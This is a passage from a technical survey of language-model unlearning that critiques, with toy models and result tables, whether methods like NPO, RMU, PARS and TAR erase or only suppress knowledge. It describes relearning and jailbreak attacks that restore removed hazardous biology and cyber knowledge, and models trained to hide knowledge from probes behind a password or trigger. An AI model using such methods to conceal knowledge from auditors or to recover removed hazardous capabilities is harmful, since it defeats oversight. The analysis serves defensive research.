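| 0.00003 | 6 | 36.3 → 70.5 | 36.1 → 58.7 | 71.6 → 71.2 | 59.4 → 59.4 |
| 0.00003 | 100 | 0.0 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.8 | 37.8 → 57.0 | 37.9 → 45.6 |

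Retain accuracy provides the clearest evidence of suppression. After 100 requests at a learning rate of 0.000005, gradient ascent had reduced it to 6.2%. Fine-tuning on the forget set, which contained none of the retain text, brought it back to 65.0%. The model must still have had most of the ability it appeared to have lost.

The forget columns are harder to interpret because Xu and colleagues fine-tuned and tested on the same material. After fine-tuning, several models scored above the original's 78.9%. They suggest that unlearning may reorganise the model's representations in a useful way, but extra training on the test text is a simpler explanation. They had no retrained reference model, so they could not measure how much that training would help a model that had never seen the text.

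At ten times the lowest learning rate, fine-tuning couldn't repair the model after 100 requests of gradient ascent. The model had also lost the retained material, so gradient ascent had destroyed the model rather than erased only the targeted material. NPO did less damage at this setting, and the model trained with it recovered part of what it had lost.

Xu and colleagues describe NPO's forgetting in the runs with six requests as easily reversible, but fine-tuning left its accuracy almost unchanged. With gradient difference, fine-tuning even lowered forget accuracy from 77.0% to 61.6%. The relearning procedure may have harmed the models in these runs, in which case a failure to recover is weak evidence of what the weights contained.

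Xu and colleagues propose an internal measure that can predict whether an attempt at recovery will succeed. In each layer, they find the two directions along which the original model's activations vary most, then measure how far unlearning moves the average activation in that plane. For gradient ascent with 100 requests, the distance averaged over layers was 133 at the highest learning rate and about 10 to 12 at the two lower ones. Accuracy had collapsed in all three cases, but only the models with small distances recovered. The measure helps separate a broken model from a suppressed one, but it can't identify erasure, since Kaleem found that a targeted edit can remove linear information without moving hidden vectors much.

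One method, gradient difference combined with WAGLE, came closer to the ideal. WAGLE restricts training to the weights that most influence forgetting. After 50 requests, forget accuracy had dropped from 78.9% to 37.8% and retain accuracy from 65.5% to 55.9%. Fine-tuning on retain text raised forget accuracy only to 46.9%, but this attack used no forgotten text. In the main experiments, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance, so a similar attack on the WAGLE model would be a fairer test. Xu and colleagues call the forgetting only "seemingly irreversible".

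### A readout that drops after unlearning

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, reports evidence for erasure. The method adapts a forensic test that shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger response to it. Dingeto gives the model a multiple-choice question and records the hidden vector at the last token of each option. Using questions that the model knows, Dingeto computes

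w = average of (vector for the correct option − mean vector for the wrong options)

To test recognition on a new question, the readout picks the option whose vector has the largest dot product with w. Chance accuracy is 0.25, but the readout usually scores around 0.3 to 0.4 on questions whose answers the models haven't learned. Dingeto calls this level the unknown-item baseline.

On models that had learned to hide their answers, the readout usually remained accurate. It scored 0.93 on a model that answers properly only when given a password, for example. After unlearning, it fell much further:

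| Model | Before unlearning | After RMU | After NPO | Unknown-item baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.85 | 0.39 | – | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.51 | – |

This evidence is stronger for RMU than for output-likelihood losses. The NPO results come from two models that other researchers had unlearned, and Dingeto describes the drop on Zephyr as partial. These models had also lost more knowledge than intended, so general damage may have weakened the readout. In a separate run, Dingeto applied RMU only to cybersecurity, and the readout fell to 0.34 on that subject but stayed at 0.68 on biology.

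Dingeto classifies a model as concealing knowledge if a prompt, password or trigger can recover it without changing the weights. If none can, Dingeto counts the knowledge as erased, while accepting that light fine-tuning may bring some of it back. A relearning test instead measures how easily someone who can change the weights could restore the knowledge.

These criteria can give opposite results in the three-number model. In the suppressor with w = 0, no prompt can make the stored fact affect the answer, so Dingeto's criterion would count the fact as erased, yet fine-tuning on A restores B. Xu and colleagues found something similar in real models. After unlearning had caused a reversible collapse, fine-tuning restored performance, but prompt attacks, jailbreaks, rounding the weights and examples in the prompt did not.

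The inference-time criterion also depends on which prompts someone has tried. Deeb and Roger cite work in which handwritten jailbreaks extracted hazardous information from RMU models that had resisted many automated attacks. By Dingeto's criterion, RMU would then count as concealment, at least in those models. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a more systematic search. It identifies the words in a question that the original model relied on for its correct answer, then emphasises them in the prompt to the unlearned model.

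Repeated sampling is another way to get an answer without changing any weights. Reisizadeh and colleagues estimated the worst leak among 64 sampled answers to each question. On MUSE-News, NPO scored 90.9, compared with 96.4 for the original model. But 64 attempts give a model many chances to guess correctly, and on TOFU, RMU scored higher than the model that still knew the answers. Without a retrained reference, these scores can't distinguish memory from guessing.

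The internal readout can also miss knowledge that a prompt would reveal. Dingeto trained a model to answer correctly when a trigger was present and to make its knowledge undetectable to the readout otherwise. Without the trigger, the readout scored 0.34, close to the baseline of 0.31, and more powerful probes did no better. With the trigger, the model answered 71% of the questions correctly. This is a deliberately difficult case, since ordinary NPO doesn't train against a probe, but it shows that a readout at baseline can't prove that the weights have lost the knowledge.

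### Which findings depend on the test?

The evidence for suppression is strongest when gradient difference is applied to pretrained knowledge. Deeb and Roger recovered facts that their fine-tuning data didn't contain, and Lee and colleagues' models also quickly regained their Korean and arithmetic abilities. For facts added by fine-tuning, the same loss can come close to erasure, as it did with the birthdays. NPO seems to partially remove such facts. Models trained with it regained little on TOFU, but Kaleem's relearning test still detected small traces of the birth cities.

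Tests give conflicting results on whether NPO erases pretrained knowledge. Reisizadeh and colleagues' probes extracted hazardous biology from an NPO version of Zephyr, while Dingeto's readout dropped to the unknown-item baseline on an NPO version of Qwen. The results conflict less than this suggests, because Dingeto found only a partial drop on Zephyr. Applying Deeb and Roger's split to the Qwen model would help settle the question. If fine-tuning on some of the biology facts restored independent ones, the low readout would reflect knowledge the model still stores but no longer expresses.

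## Can hidden activations supply the missing signal?

The probes described so far examined models after unlearning. A loss can also use hidden activations during training, and so act on a stored fact that no longer affects the output. In the suppressor version of the three-number model z = w·h + b, w is 0, so an output-likelihood loss has zero gradient with respect to h, and the stored fact does not change. Suppose we add the term κh²/2 to the loss, where κ is a positive constant. The term's derivative with respect to h is κh, whatever the value of w, so each training step shrinks h.

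This term is κ/2 for the suppressor, where h is 1, and 0 for the eraser and the retrained reference, where h is 0. Any useful signal must likewise have different values for a model that only blocks the answer and one that never learned it. A training loss should also be lowest at the reference's level, or training will go past that level, as it does with gradient ascent.

In a real network nobody knows which numbers play the part of h, so each method needs a substitute for it.

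### Pushing activations towards a random vector

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, uses the position of the activations. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, developed the approach to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity; one version of the paper calls it CUT. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) gives the RMU loss as

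L_RMU = E_forget[(1/T) Σ_t ‖h_t − c·u‖²] + α E_retain[(1/T) Σ_t ‖h_t − h_t^orig‖²]

h_t is the hidden vector at token t in one chosen layer, h_t^orig is the same vector in the model before unlearning, and T is the number of tokens in the text. The first term pulls the hidden vector of every token in the forget text towards a single point, c·u. The second term, weighted by α, keeps the hidden vectors on retain text close to their original values.

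The vector u is a unit vector with a random direction that stays fixed during training. According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), its elements come from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and a later variant sets the scale c in proportion to the length of the original activations. The layer where the loss applies and the layers that training may change are separate choices, according to *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026). In Kaleem's experiment on Qwen3, for example, the loss was applied at block 21 of 28, and training changed only the feed-forward layers of blocks 18 to 20.

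RMU's forget loss fails the test above. Kaleem set the target's length to 3.5 times that of an average activation. If we call the average length 1 and assume that ordinary activations are roughly perpendicular to u, the squared distance to the target is about 1² + 3.5² = 13.25 for the original model, for a model that blocks the answer in its last layer, and for the retrained reference. The loss becomes small only when the model processes forget text in a way that no retrained model would.

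### Why moving an activation doesn't remove the fact

Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, split RMU's forget loss into two parts. For m hidden vectors z_j with mean z̄,

(1/m) Σ_j ‖z_j − c·u‖² = ‖z̄ − c·u‖² + (1/m) Σ_j ‖z_j − z̄‖²

The first part measures how far the average vector is from the target, and the second measures how widely the vectors spread around their average. Only the spread can carry information about which answer is right, because the first part falls just as much when every vector shifts by the same amount.

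If the model represents "Paris" as +1 and "Cairo" as −1 along a single direction, and the target is 10, the loss starts at 100 + 1 = 101. Shifting both values by 10, to 11 and 9, lowers the loss to 1. That is 99% of the possible reduction, but the two answers are as far apart as before. Squeezing them to 10.1 and 9.9 lowers the loss to 0.01, and a probe with its threshold at 10 still separates them perfectly. Real activations also vary for other reasons, so squeezing would make the answer harder to read, but only a complete collapse removes the difference.

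Image classifiers show the same gap between how much features change and how much information they lose. In *Erase at the Core*, Lee, Kim and Kim (2026) made a ResNet-50 network forget 100 of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet photo collection. They measured how similar its features remained to the original's and how much information about the forgotten classes its intermediate layers still held. The information score is 0 for the retrained reference and 1 for the original.

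| Model | Similarity to original (0–100) | Remaining information |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 1 |
| Retrained reference | 86.2 | 0 |
| DELETE | 97.2 | 0.73 |
| SCRUB | 52.6 | 0.70 |
| Erase at the Core | 38.7 | 0.05 |

DELETE and SCRUB left about the same amount of information, although SCRUB changed the features far more. The retrained reference has no leftover information but is still quite similar to the original, since both networks learned to recognise the other 900 classes. Lee, Kim and Kim's method pulls features of forgotten images towards those of retained images at several depths. It leaves almost no information, but the resulting model is much less similar to the original than the reference is. Lee, Kim and Kim count low similarity as success, so a model can score better by moving away from the reference it should match.

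Even a complete collapse at RMU's chosen layer would leave other parts of the network unchanged. In Kaleem's Qwen3 model, blocks 0 to 17 and 21 to 27 kept their original weights. The lower blocks still compute whatever they did before about a person's birth city, and the upper blocks can still use it if it reaches them. Fine-tuning may only have to undo the change in three feed-forward layers, which would help explain why this model relearned so fast. Unlearning had moved its activations for forgotten people 2.9 to 3.4 times as far as those for the controls, compared with 1.04 to 1.24 times for the NPO models.

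RMU can also learn a topic detector like the one in the selective suppressor. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* describes the method as very sensitive to keywords. Once a hazardous concept appears in a prompt, the activations of all later tokens become distorted. A model that detects the topic and then distorts the activations that follow can satisfy both terms of the loss without losing its knowledge of the topic.

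Kaleem's failed attempts on GPT-2 show another consequence of using a loss that doesn't specify which fact to remove. GPT-2's hidden vector at the first position of a text has a length of about 3,000, compared with about 87 elsewhere. Because RMU squares distances, almost all of the update went into moving that one vector, and the model kept answering every forget question correctly. When Kaleem excluded the first position, the forget and retain terms pulled the hidden vectors for the same words in opposite directions, because both sets of questions used the same templates, such as "was born in the city of". Kaleem then applied the loss only at the last token of the question and at the answer, which eventually worked on Qwen3 but not on GPT-2.

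Li and colleagues reported that linear probes couldn't recover the knowledge their method, RMU, had removed, but Reisizadeh and colleagues later extracted a good deal from RMU models with a probe that generates text. This suggests making the probe part of training, so that the loss responds to what the activations reveal about the answer.

### Training against a probe

Reisizadeh and colleagues do this in PARS (Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression), which they propose alongside their theorem on hidden and visible information. They choose a set of layers and attach a probe to each. From that layer's hidden vector, the probe tries to predict the next token of the forget text. Its loss at layer ℓ is

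L_p^(ℓ)(θ, φ) = E_forget[−(1/|x|) Σ_t log P_φ(x_t | h_t^(ℓ))]

where θ stands for the model's weights, φ for the probes' weights, and h_t^(ℓ) for the hidden vector just before the model predicts token x_t. A low probe loss means that the layer makes the forget text easy to recover.

The model and the probes then train towards opposite goals:

min_θ max_φ { L_f(θ) + α L_r(θ) − (β/n) Σ_ℓ L_p^(ℓ)(θ, φ) }

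L_f is the NPO loss, L_r is ordinary training loss on the retain set, and n is the number of probed layers. Because of the minus sign, the probes maximise the expression by recovering the forget text as accurately as possible, and the model minimises it partly by making that recovery less accurate. The published objective assumes that the probes are fully trained for the model's current weights.

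The probe term's gradient enters the network at the probed layer and flows back through the earlier layers, so a blockage in later layers can't stop it. In the three-number model, a probe attached to h would still produce a gradient on h when w is 0. Unlike RMU's loss, the probe loss should also differ between a suppressed model and the reference, since Kaleem's linear probe separated the two well.

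Reisizadeh and colleagues used layers 8, 10, 12 and 14 of a 16-layer Llama model for TOFU, and layers 24, 26, 28 and 30 of a 32-layer one for MUSE-News. They trained for six passes over the data, with β set to 0.5 for TOFU and 0.75 for MUSE-News. The probes added about two hours to NPO's training time on each benchmark, though the paper is inconsistent about which benchmark went from one hour to three and which from two to four. The probes also increased GPU memory use by an estimated 50% on TOFU and 15% on MUSE-News.

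### How well PARS works

The strongest result is on MUSE-News. One baseline there was NPO combined with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method meant to resist relearning. In the table, arrows show scores before and after the relearning test from the previous section. The "worst of 64" column gives the repeated-sampling score, which Reisizadeh and colleagues estimated from 200 answers per question.

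| Method | Verbatim text | Forget questions | Worst of 64 | Retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | 63.7 | 96.4 | 55.2 |
| NPO | 0.3 → 41.5 | 41.3 → 50.1 | 90.9 | 41.8 |
| NPO with SAM | 0.0 → 41.3 | 42.3 → 50.1 | 83.3 | 42.6 |
| PARS | 0.9 → 26.8 | 40.1 → 45.3 | 80.6 | 41.7 |

After relearning, PARS scored 35% below SAM on verbatim text and 10% below it on forget questions. The paper's text gives these reductions as 61% and 19%, which don't match its scores. The advantage is still substantial for verbatim text, where no other baseline finished below 39.5. PARS kept about as much retained knowledge as the other unlearning methods, but all of them scored at least 12 points below the original model.

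This comparison had no retrained reference, but Fan and colleagues' figure of 20.75 for verbatim text, from the same benchmark and base model, gives a rough idea of what one would score. By that standard, PARS's 0.9 before relearning was far too low. Its 26.8 afterwards may be about right, since a reference would presumably also gain a few points from the same fine-tuning.

On TOFU, PARS answered 13.0% of questions correctly before relearning, against 18.6% for NPO. Both reached 20.4% after relearning, a gain of 7.4 points for PARS and 1.8 for NPO. Making the answers harder to read from the hidden layers therefore did not lower accuracy after relearning below NPO's. PARS did slightly better over repeated sampling, scoring 73.7 against 75.9 for NPO and 84.3 for the original model. It also finished below RMU, which reached 26.4% after relearning, so a targeted activation loss seems to work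 better than a random displacement.

### Erasing an entity's signature

Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, looked for a direction in activation space that represents a particular person. Their method, the Knowledge Immunization Framework (KIF), begins with prompts about a real person that range from direct questions to ones containing false claims. It records activations inside the model's feed-forward layers and computes a signature:

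d = mean(activations on these prompts) − mean(artificial activations made from random noise)

Then a small module rescales the part of each hidden vector that lies along d, after d has been scaled to length 1:

h′ = h + a(h·d)d

When a is at its starting value of −1, this removes the component along d and leaves all perpendicular components unchanged. The module switches on only when h·d is unusually large.

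Using random noise as the comparison is a weakness, because real text differs from noise in many ways unrelated to the person. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge that the noise may not always separate activations about the subject from those on other topics. Prompts about other people would be a better control. Removing one direction also leaves any information that the model represents along other directions.

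The module is temporary. To make the change permanent, Mahmood and colleagues pair the refusals it produces with the original model's factual answers and train a small set of added weights on these pairs. The loss combines DPO with penalties on the factual answer and on the person's name, a term that keeps output probabilities on harmless prompts close to the original model's, and a penalty on changing weights that matter for other abilities. Every term except the last depends only on output probabilities. The activations influence which examples the model trains on, but the loss doesn't measure whether the signature has gone.

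The test for "true erasure" also relies on outputs. A model qualifies if it mentions the person's name in at most 5% of responses and scores below 1 on EL10, which summarises how much probability the model gives to the name early in a response. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0% and 0.066. When Mahmood and colleagues left out the penalty on factual answers, the model scored 0% and 0.098. They labelled it as obfuscating, although those scores still meet the definition of true erasure. On TOFU, KIF reached a forget quality of 0.99. Forget quality is a p-value from comparing the model's answer probabilities with the retrained reference's, so a high value shows similar outputs.

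In this version, Mahmood and colleagues claim more than their tests support. They report near-perfect erasure but no relearning or jailbreak results, and they acknowledge that nothing guarantees the knowledge is beyond recovery. In a later version, they claim only that the method weakens the relevant representations, without guaranteeing deletion. That claim is easier to defend, since neither the loss nor the main measures could establish anything stronger.

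### A probe that learns the answers for itself

PARS measures activations directly, so its value depends on what its probes detect. Each probe has as many weights as the unembedding matrix, about 263 million for the Llama model used on TOFU. A probe that large could memorise the 400 questions and answers in the forget set instead of reading the answers from the activations.

A prompt can be identified from its hidden vectors, so such a probe could succeed even on the reference model's activations. The penalty would then push a model with nothing to forget to make its activations for different questions hard to tell apart.

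Kaleem avoided this problem by testing each probe only on people it had not been trained on, keeping all prompts about one person in the same group. A loss could use the same idea by fitting the probes on half of the people, applying the penalty to the other half, and then swapping the halves. A probe that had only memorised individual answers would have no advantage on the other half. The loss would still need a comparison with the retrained reference, because some answers can be guessed from names and general knowledge.

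### Hiding the text too well

PARS rewards a high probe loss even after the activations have become less informative than those of a retrained reference model. The probes predict every token of the forget text, including words such as "was" and "the" that any competent model can predict from context. The reference model would keep that ability, but PARS penalises it.

A fully trained probe limits how high the loss can rise, because even if it can't use the hidden vector, it can predict from how often each token occurs. But if the probe's training lags behind the model's, the model can raise the loss simply by moving its activations to where the outdated probe makes large mistakes.

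The TOFU results suggest that PARS overshoots. Reisizadeh and colleagues scored the forget text by how many standard deviations each true token's log-probability lay from the average over the vocabulary, using the lowest 40% of tokens. The original model scored −1.8, the other unlearned models between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS −104.6. They treat lower scores as better unlearning. But a model that had never seen the text would hardly assign it such a low probability, so anyone with access to token probabilities could probably tell that this model had been unlearned. The score is computed from the outputs, and PARS's objective includes NPO, so the extreme value doesn't show what the hidden layers contain.

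Shkabrii and colleagues' own method, PINT, has a similar problem with its target. It trains the final-layer vectors on forget text to be statistically independent of the next token. The measure it minimises is large when positions with the same next token have similar hidden vectors, and zero when the two are independent. They prove that this measure limits how many forgotten tokens the model can predict beyond the roughly 1% that lucky guesses would get right on TOFU. But a retrained reference predicts many ordinary words correctly, so its vectors aren't independent of the next token either. PINT also acts only on the final layer, so a model could satisfy it by blocking the fact just below that layer.

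A better target would be the reference's own readability. If L_ref is the loss of a probe trained on the reference's activations, the penalty could be

(L_p(θ, φ) − L_ref)²

with the probe still trained to read as well as it can. Suppose the probe loss is 0.2 nats per token for the original and 1.5 for the reference. The penalty falls from 1.69 to 0 as the model reaches 1.5, and it rises again if the model goes on to 3. Where no reference exists, probe losses on comparable text about invented people that the model has never encountered could give a rough estimate of L_ref.

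### What a defeated probe can miss

Even with the right target and a proper split, a failed probe shows only that this kind of probe can't read the fact from these layers. Let s be +1 or −1 depending on the answer, and let r be +1 or −1 depending on something unrelated, such as whether the person's name has an even number of letters. Suppose a layer holds the two numbers r and r·s. If r and s are independent and each value is equally common, neither number correlates with s, nor does any weighted sum of them, so a logistic-regression probe learns nothing. But multiplying the two numbers gives r²s = s, and later layers can compute such products.

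Training against a linear probe may therefore teach a model to store the fact in a form that only a more powerful probe can read. To check, auditors should train new probes after unlearning, include nonlinear ones, and attach them to layers that the training did not cover. For PARS on MUSE-News, those layers would include the first three quarters of the network.

A wider search still can't find a fact that exists only in the weights. Change the toy model so that

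z = s_A·m + b

for fact A, and the same with s_B for fact B. The number m is now a shared signal from the lower layers that starts the lookup, and s_A and s_B are weights in an upper layer that supply the answers. Before unlearning, m is 1 and both weights are 6. If unlearning sets m to 0, the product is 0 for both facts and no activation anywhere depends on the stored answers. Every answer probe fails, however powerful it is, just as it would on a model that never learned the facts.

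Fine-tuning on A then has a gradient of 6 on m and 0 on s_A, per unit of gradient on A's logit. The first steps restore the shared signal, which also brings back B. Such a model would produce the pattern Kaleem found in NPO and RMU models, with linear probes near the reference's level and relearning above it. An activation loss can't penalise what remains in this model, because the difference appears only in how the weights respond to further training.

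## Can an objective reward resistance to relearning?

In the last example, no probe could find the stored answers, but fine-tuning on one fact brought back another. An objective can measure this response to fine-tuning directly. At each step of unlearning, the developer fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model, scores the copy, and changes the original so that the next copy will score better.

### A loss computed after fine-tuning

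Take two forgotten facts, A and B, neither of which reveals the other. Starting from the current weights θ, train the copy on A for k ordinary steps:

θ₀ = θ, and θ_(i+1) = θ_i + η ∇log p(A; θ_i)

The look-ahead forget loss is the log-probability that the copy then gives to B:

L_ahead(θ) = log p(B; θ_k)

The objective also includes a retain loss on the original model. When k = 0, the objective is gradient ascent on B. When k > 0, it is no longer an output-likelihood loss, because θ_k depends on the model's gradients as well as its outputs.

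In the three-number model, the suppressor (w = 0, h = 1) and the eraser (w = 6, h = 0) have the same gradient-ascent loss, −2.13. After fine-tuning restores A, B is at 0.81 in the suppressor and 0.137 in the eraser, so their look-ahead losses are −0.21 and −1.99. Lower is better, so the eraser now scores better.

It also lets training act on the stored fact. In the fine-tuned copy of the suppressor, w has grown from 0 to about 2, so B's logit depends on h_B again and the update can shrink h_B.

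### Tamper-resistant training

The early large-scale version of this idea for language models is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They wanted developers to be able to publish a model's weights without letting anyone restore dangerous knowledge by fine-tuning. The objective is

min_θ λ_TR E_attack[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain L_retain(θ)

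Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated fine-tuning run of up to 64 steps. L_retain combines the ordinary training loss on retain text with a penalty for changing that text's hidden vectors.

Differentiating through 64 training steps would take a lot of compute. Tamirisa and colleagues instead compute the gradient at the fine-tuned copy and apply it to the original weights, as if fine-tuning had added a fixed displacement to them. They also reuse intermediate points of each fine-tuning run as shorter attacks.

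L_TR was first defined as the negative of the attacker's training loss. The model learned to make the attacker's loss explode for the first few steps, but the loss then fell and stayed low. The next version of L_TR instead maximised the entropy of the copy's predictions on forget text, which pushes them towards a uniform distribution. Eventually, the entropy stayed high throughout the simulated run.

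Before this stage, an ordinary unlearning step pushes hidden vectors for forget text towards random ones. The table gives accuracy for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and guessing would score 25%. The last column averages accuracy over 24 to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

| Subject | Model | General knowledge | Hazardous questions | After attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Original | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
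| | RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| | TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | Original | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| | RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| | TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | Original | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| | RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
| | TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

TAR resisted these attacks far better than RMU, but its accuracy on general knowledge fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Most of the resistance came from the attacks simulated during training. With the initial step alone, accuracy on the biology questions returned to 61.6% after the model was attacked.

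It is less clear that TAR removed the knowledge. In one 1,000-step attack on the biology model, the attacker's loss never fell below 7 nats per token, and the predictions stayed close to uniform for the first 200 steps. A model that had never read about biological weapons would still predict the ordinary words in such text, and would soon improve with training. In the Korean experiment, small models trained from scratch had a loss of about 4.9 nats on English, though this is a rough comparison because the tokeniser was different. TAR seems to have made the model unable to learn from this kind of text.

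Other observations fit that reading. When TAR kept accuracy on hazardous questions low after an attack, accuracy on general knowledge was also low, so the attack had damaged the whole model. The damage depends on the topic of the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning the biology model on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and left its score on hazardous questions near chance. But Tamirisa and colleagues point out that a user could ruin the model by accident if their fine-tuning data contained some of the forbidden biology.

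### Resistance to the simulated attack only

An earlier version of TAR failed when the attacker fine-tuned first on retain text and then on biology text, which raised accuracy on the hazardous questions to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of this attack to training, accuracy after 500-step versions was only 29.7%. They take this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses one at a time. It equally suggests that the defence covers attacks similar to those used in training. TAR was less reliable when attackers used unfamiliar learning rates or trained only a small set of added weights, and at 1,000 steps the result varied with the order of the training data.

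The three-number model can reproduce this failure. Suppose unlearning pushes w past 0 to −2 and leaves both stored values at 1. The retain loss doesn't penalize this if w serves only the forgotten topic. When someone fine-tunes on A, the gradient lowers w further to −2.5 and makes h_A negative, so their product is positive. A's probability returns to 0.982, but B stays improbable because its stored value is still 1 and w is negative.

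| Model | w | h_B | B before | B after training everything on A | B after training only w on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor | 0 | 1 | 0.119 | 0.81 | 0.982 |
| Suppressor pushed past 0 | −2 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.046 | 0.982 |
| Eraser | 6 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.137 | 0.119 |

The second model gets a better look-ahead loss than the eraser (−3.09 versus −1.99), although it still stores the fact. An attacker who trains only w recovers B completely from the second model. The same attack does nothing to the eraser, because its h_A is 0, which makes the gradient on w 0. Simulating both attacks would reveal that the second model still stores the fact, but a developer can't simulate every choice of data, learning rate and trainable weights.

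### Sharpness-aware unlearning

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, replace the simulated run with a single step in the worst direction. An NPO-unlearned model had begun to give hazardous biology answers again after one pass over as few as 20 forget examples. Their remedy is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), the method already met as a baseline for UNDO and PARS. For a forget loss L_f and a retain loss L_r, the objective is

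min_θ { max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_f(θ + δ) + λ L_r(θ) }

The change δ plays the part of the attacker. It may alter any weights, but its total length can't exceed ρ. For small ρ, the loss is nearly linear around θ, so the worst δ points along the gradient:

δ* = ρ ∇L_f / ‖∇L_f‖

Putting this back into the loss gives

L_f(θ + δ*) ≈ L_f(θ) + ρ‖∇L_f(θ)‖

SAM also penalizes the steepness of the forget loss. A model scores well on this objective if no small change to its weights makes the forgotten answers much more likely.

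The penalty can favour suppression. Suppose L_f is the average log-probability of A and B, and ρ = 0.1. The gradient has length 1.25 in the suppressor and 3.84 in the eraser, because the eraser's w of 6 makes its output very sensitive to h. The SAM losses are therefore about −2.00 for the suppressor and −1.74 for the eraser. A steep loss can mean that the model can easily learn the answer from new data, as we would expect of a capable model never trained on it. SAM raises the forget loss on the same examples it is meant to protect, so it can't distinguish fresh learning from recovery. Testing on a separate fact B avoids that problem.

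Combining SAM with NPO creates another shortcut. NPO's gradient shrinks as the answer becomes improbable, so over-suppressing the answer lowers both the loss and SAM's sharpness penalty.

Fan and colleagues report that SAM and other smoothing methods consistently improved resistance to relearning on WMDP and MUSE, and also helped against jailbreak prompts. But in the MUSE-News results from Reisizadeh and colleagues, adding SAM to NPO made almost no difference to how much verbatim text came back.

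### Relearning convergence delay

A model can also start further from the forgotten answer, or approach it more slowly. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, combine the two in one number. They fine-tune on the forget set, subtract the lowest achievable loss L* from the loss L_t at each time t, and add up the remainder:

RCD = ∫₀^∞ (L_t − L*) dt

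The delay is the excess loss summed over relearning steps, in practice a finite number of them. If the excess loss starts at E and decays as Ee^(−rt), the delay is E/r. A model that starts at 2 nats and closes the gap at a rate of 0.1 per step has a delay of 20, as does one that starts at 4 nats and closes it at 0.2. A strongly over-suppressed model that relearns fast can therefore have the same delay as a less suppressed model that relearns slowly.

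Tran and Woo prove an upper bound on the delay for gradient descent. Let λ₁ and λ_d be the largest and smallest curvatures of the forget-set loss at the unlearned weights. Their ratio, the condition number, is large when the loss surface is a long, narrow valley. With step size 1/λ₁, each step removes at least a share λ_d/λ₁ of the excess loss. Adding up the resulting exponential decay gives

RCD ≤ (λ₁/λ_d)(L₀ − L*)

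where L₀ is the loss before relearning. The proof assumes that the loss is convex, that fine-tuning reaches the same optimum from any starting point, and that the condition number never rises during training. Neural networks break the first assumption, and many have directions with no curvature at all, where λ_d is 0 and the bound is infinite. In the simplest convex case, a quadratic bowl, the curvature is the same everywhere, so unlearning can't change the condition number and can only raise L₀. Raising an upper bound also doesn't guarantee that the quantity below it rises.

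As a guide to designing a method, the bound suggests raising the forget loss and the condition number together. New networks tend to have high condition numbers, so Tran and Woo move the weights a little way back towards a random start at every step:

θ_t = αθ_(t−1) + (1 − α)N_t − η∇L_r + cη∇L_f

In this formula, L_f is the ordinary training loss on the forget set, L_r is the loss on the retain set, and N_t is fresh random noise. The last term raises L_f. UNDO also shrinks the weights and adds noise, but it does so once and then repairs the model.

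The method did well on image classifiers. When a network had to forget 30% of its training images in a set with 200 classes, the noisy version without gradient ascent scored 50.8% on those images and 88.1% on the retained ones, compared with 47.0% and 93.0% for the retrained reference. It also had a high relearning delay. SalUn, a method that alters only selected weights, had a high delay too, but it scored 56.9% on the retained images, which suggests that damage alone can produce a long delay.

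The results reversed for Stable Diffusion, an image-generation model. Tran and Woo removed nudity from the model using an existing method, ESD, and added their own terms to it. They measured relearning with Adam, the optimiser normally used for such models.

| Method | Share of nude images | Relearning delay |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.413 | 538.0 |
| ESD with noise | 0.224 | 524.1 |
| ESD with noise and gradient ascent | 0.330 | 517.2 |

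The noise nearly halved the unwanted images but made the concept slightly quicker to relearn. Tran and Woo attribute this to Adam, which their theory doesn't cover. An attacker can choose the optimiser, so a guarantee that covers only gradient descent would give little protection even if its assumptions held.

### Distance from the original weights

Simulated fine-tuning adds a lot of computation to every training step. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) looked for a sign of resistance in the weights that takes less computation to measure. They worked with small image classifiers, for which they could train a reference model on everything except the forget data.

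The main forget set was 500 unusual photographs of aeroplanes, a tenth of that class in CIFAR-10. The experiments used unusual photographs because a model classifies typical ones correctly even if it was never trained on them, which leaves nothing to measure. The reference model, retrained without the forget set, classified slightly under half of the unusual photographs correctly.

Several unlearned models had about the same accuracy, including those made with SCRUB, random relabelling and circuit breakers (which change hidden vectors). Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned them on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the forgotten photographs jumped to nearly 100%, while the accuracy of the reference, which had never seen those photographs, did not change. This is strong evidence of suppression, since the fine-tuning used no forgotten images and taught the reference little about them. Fine-tuning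 on retain images from the original training run restored more accuracy than fine-tuning on new images of the same kind.

The methods that resisted this attack had moved the weights further from their original values. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore tried to increase the distance on purpose, in one case by training on

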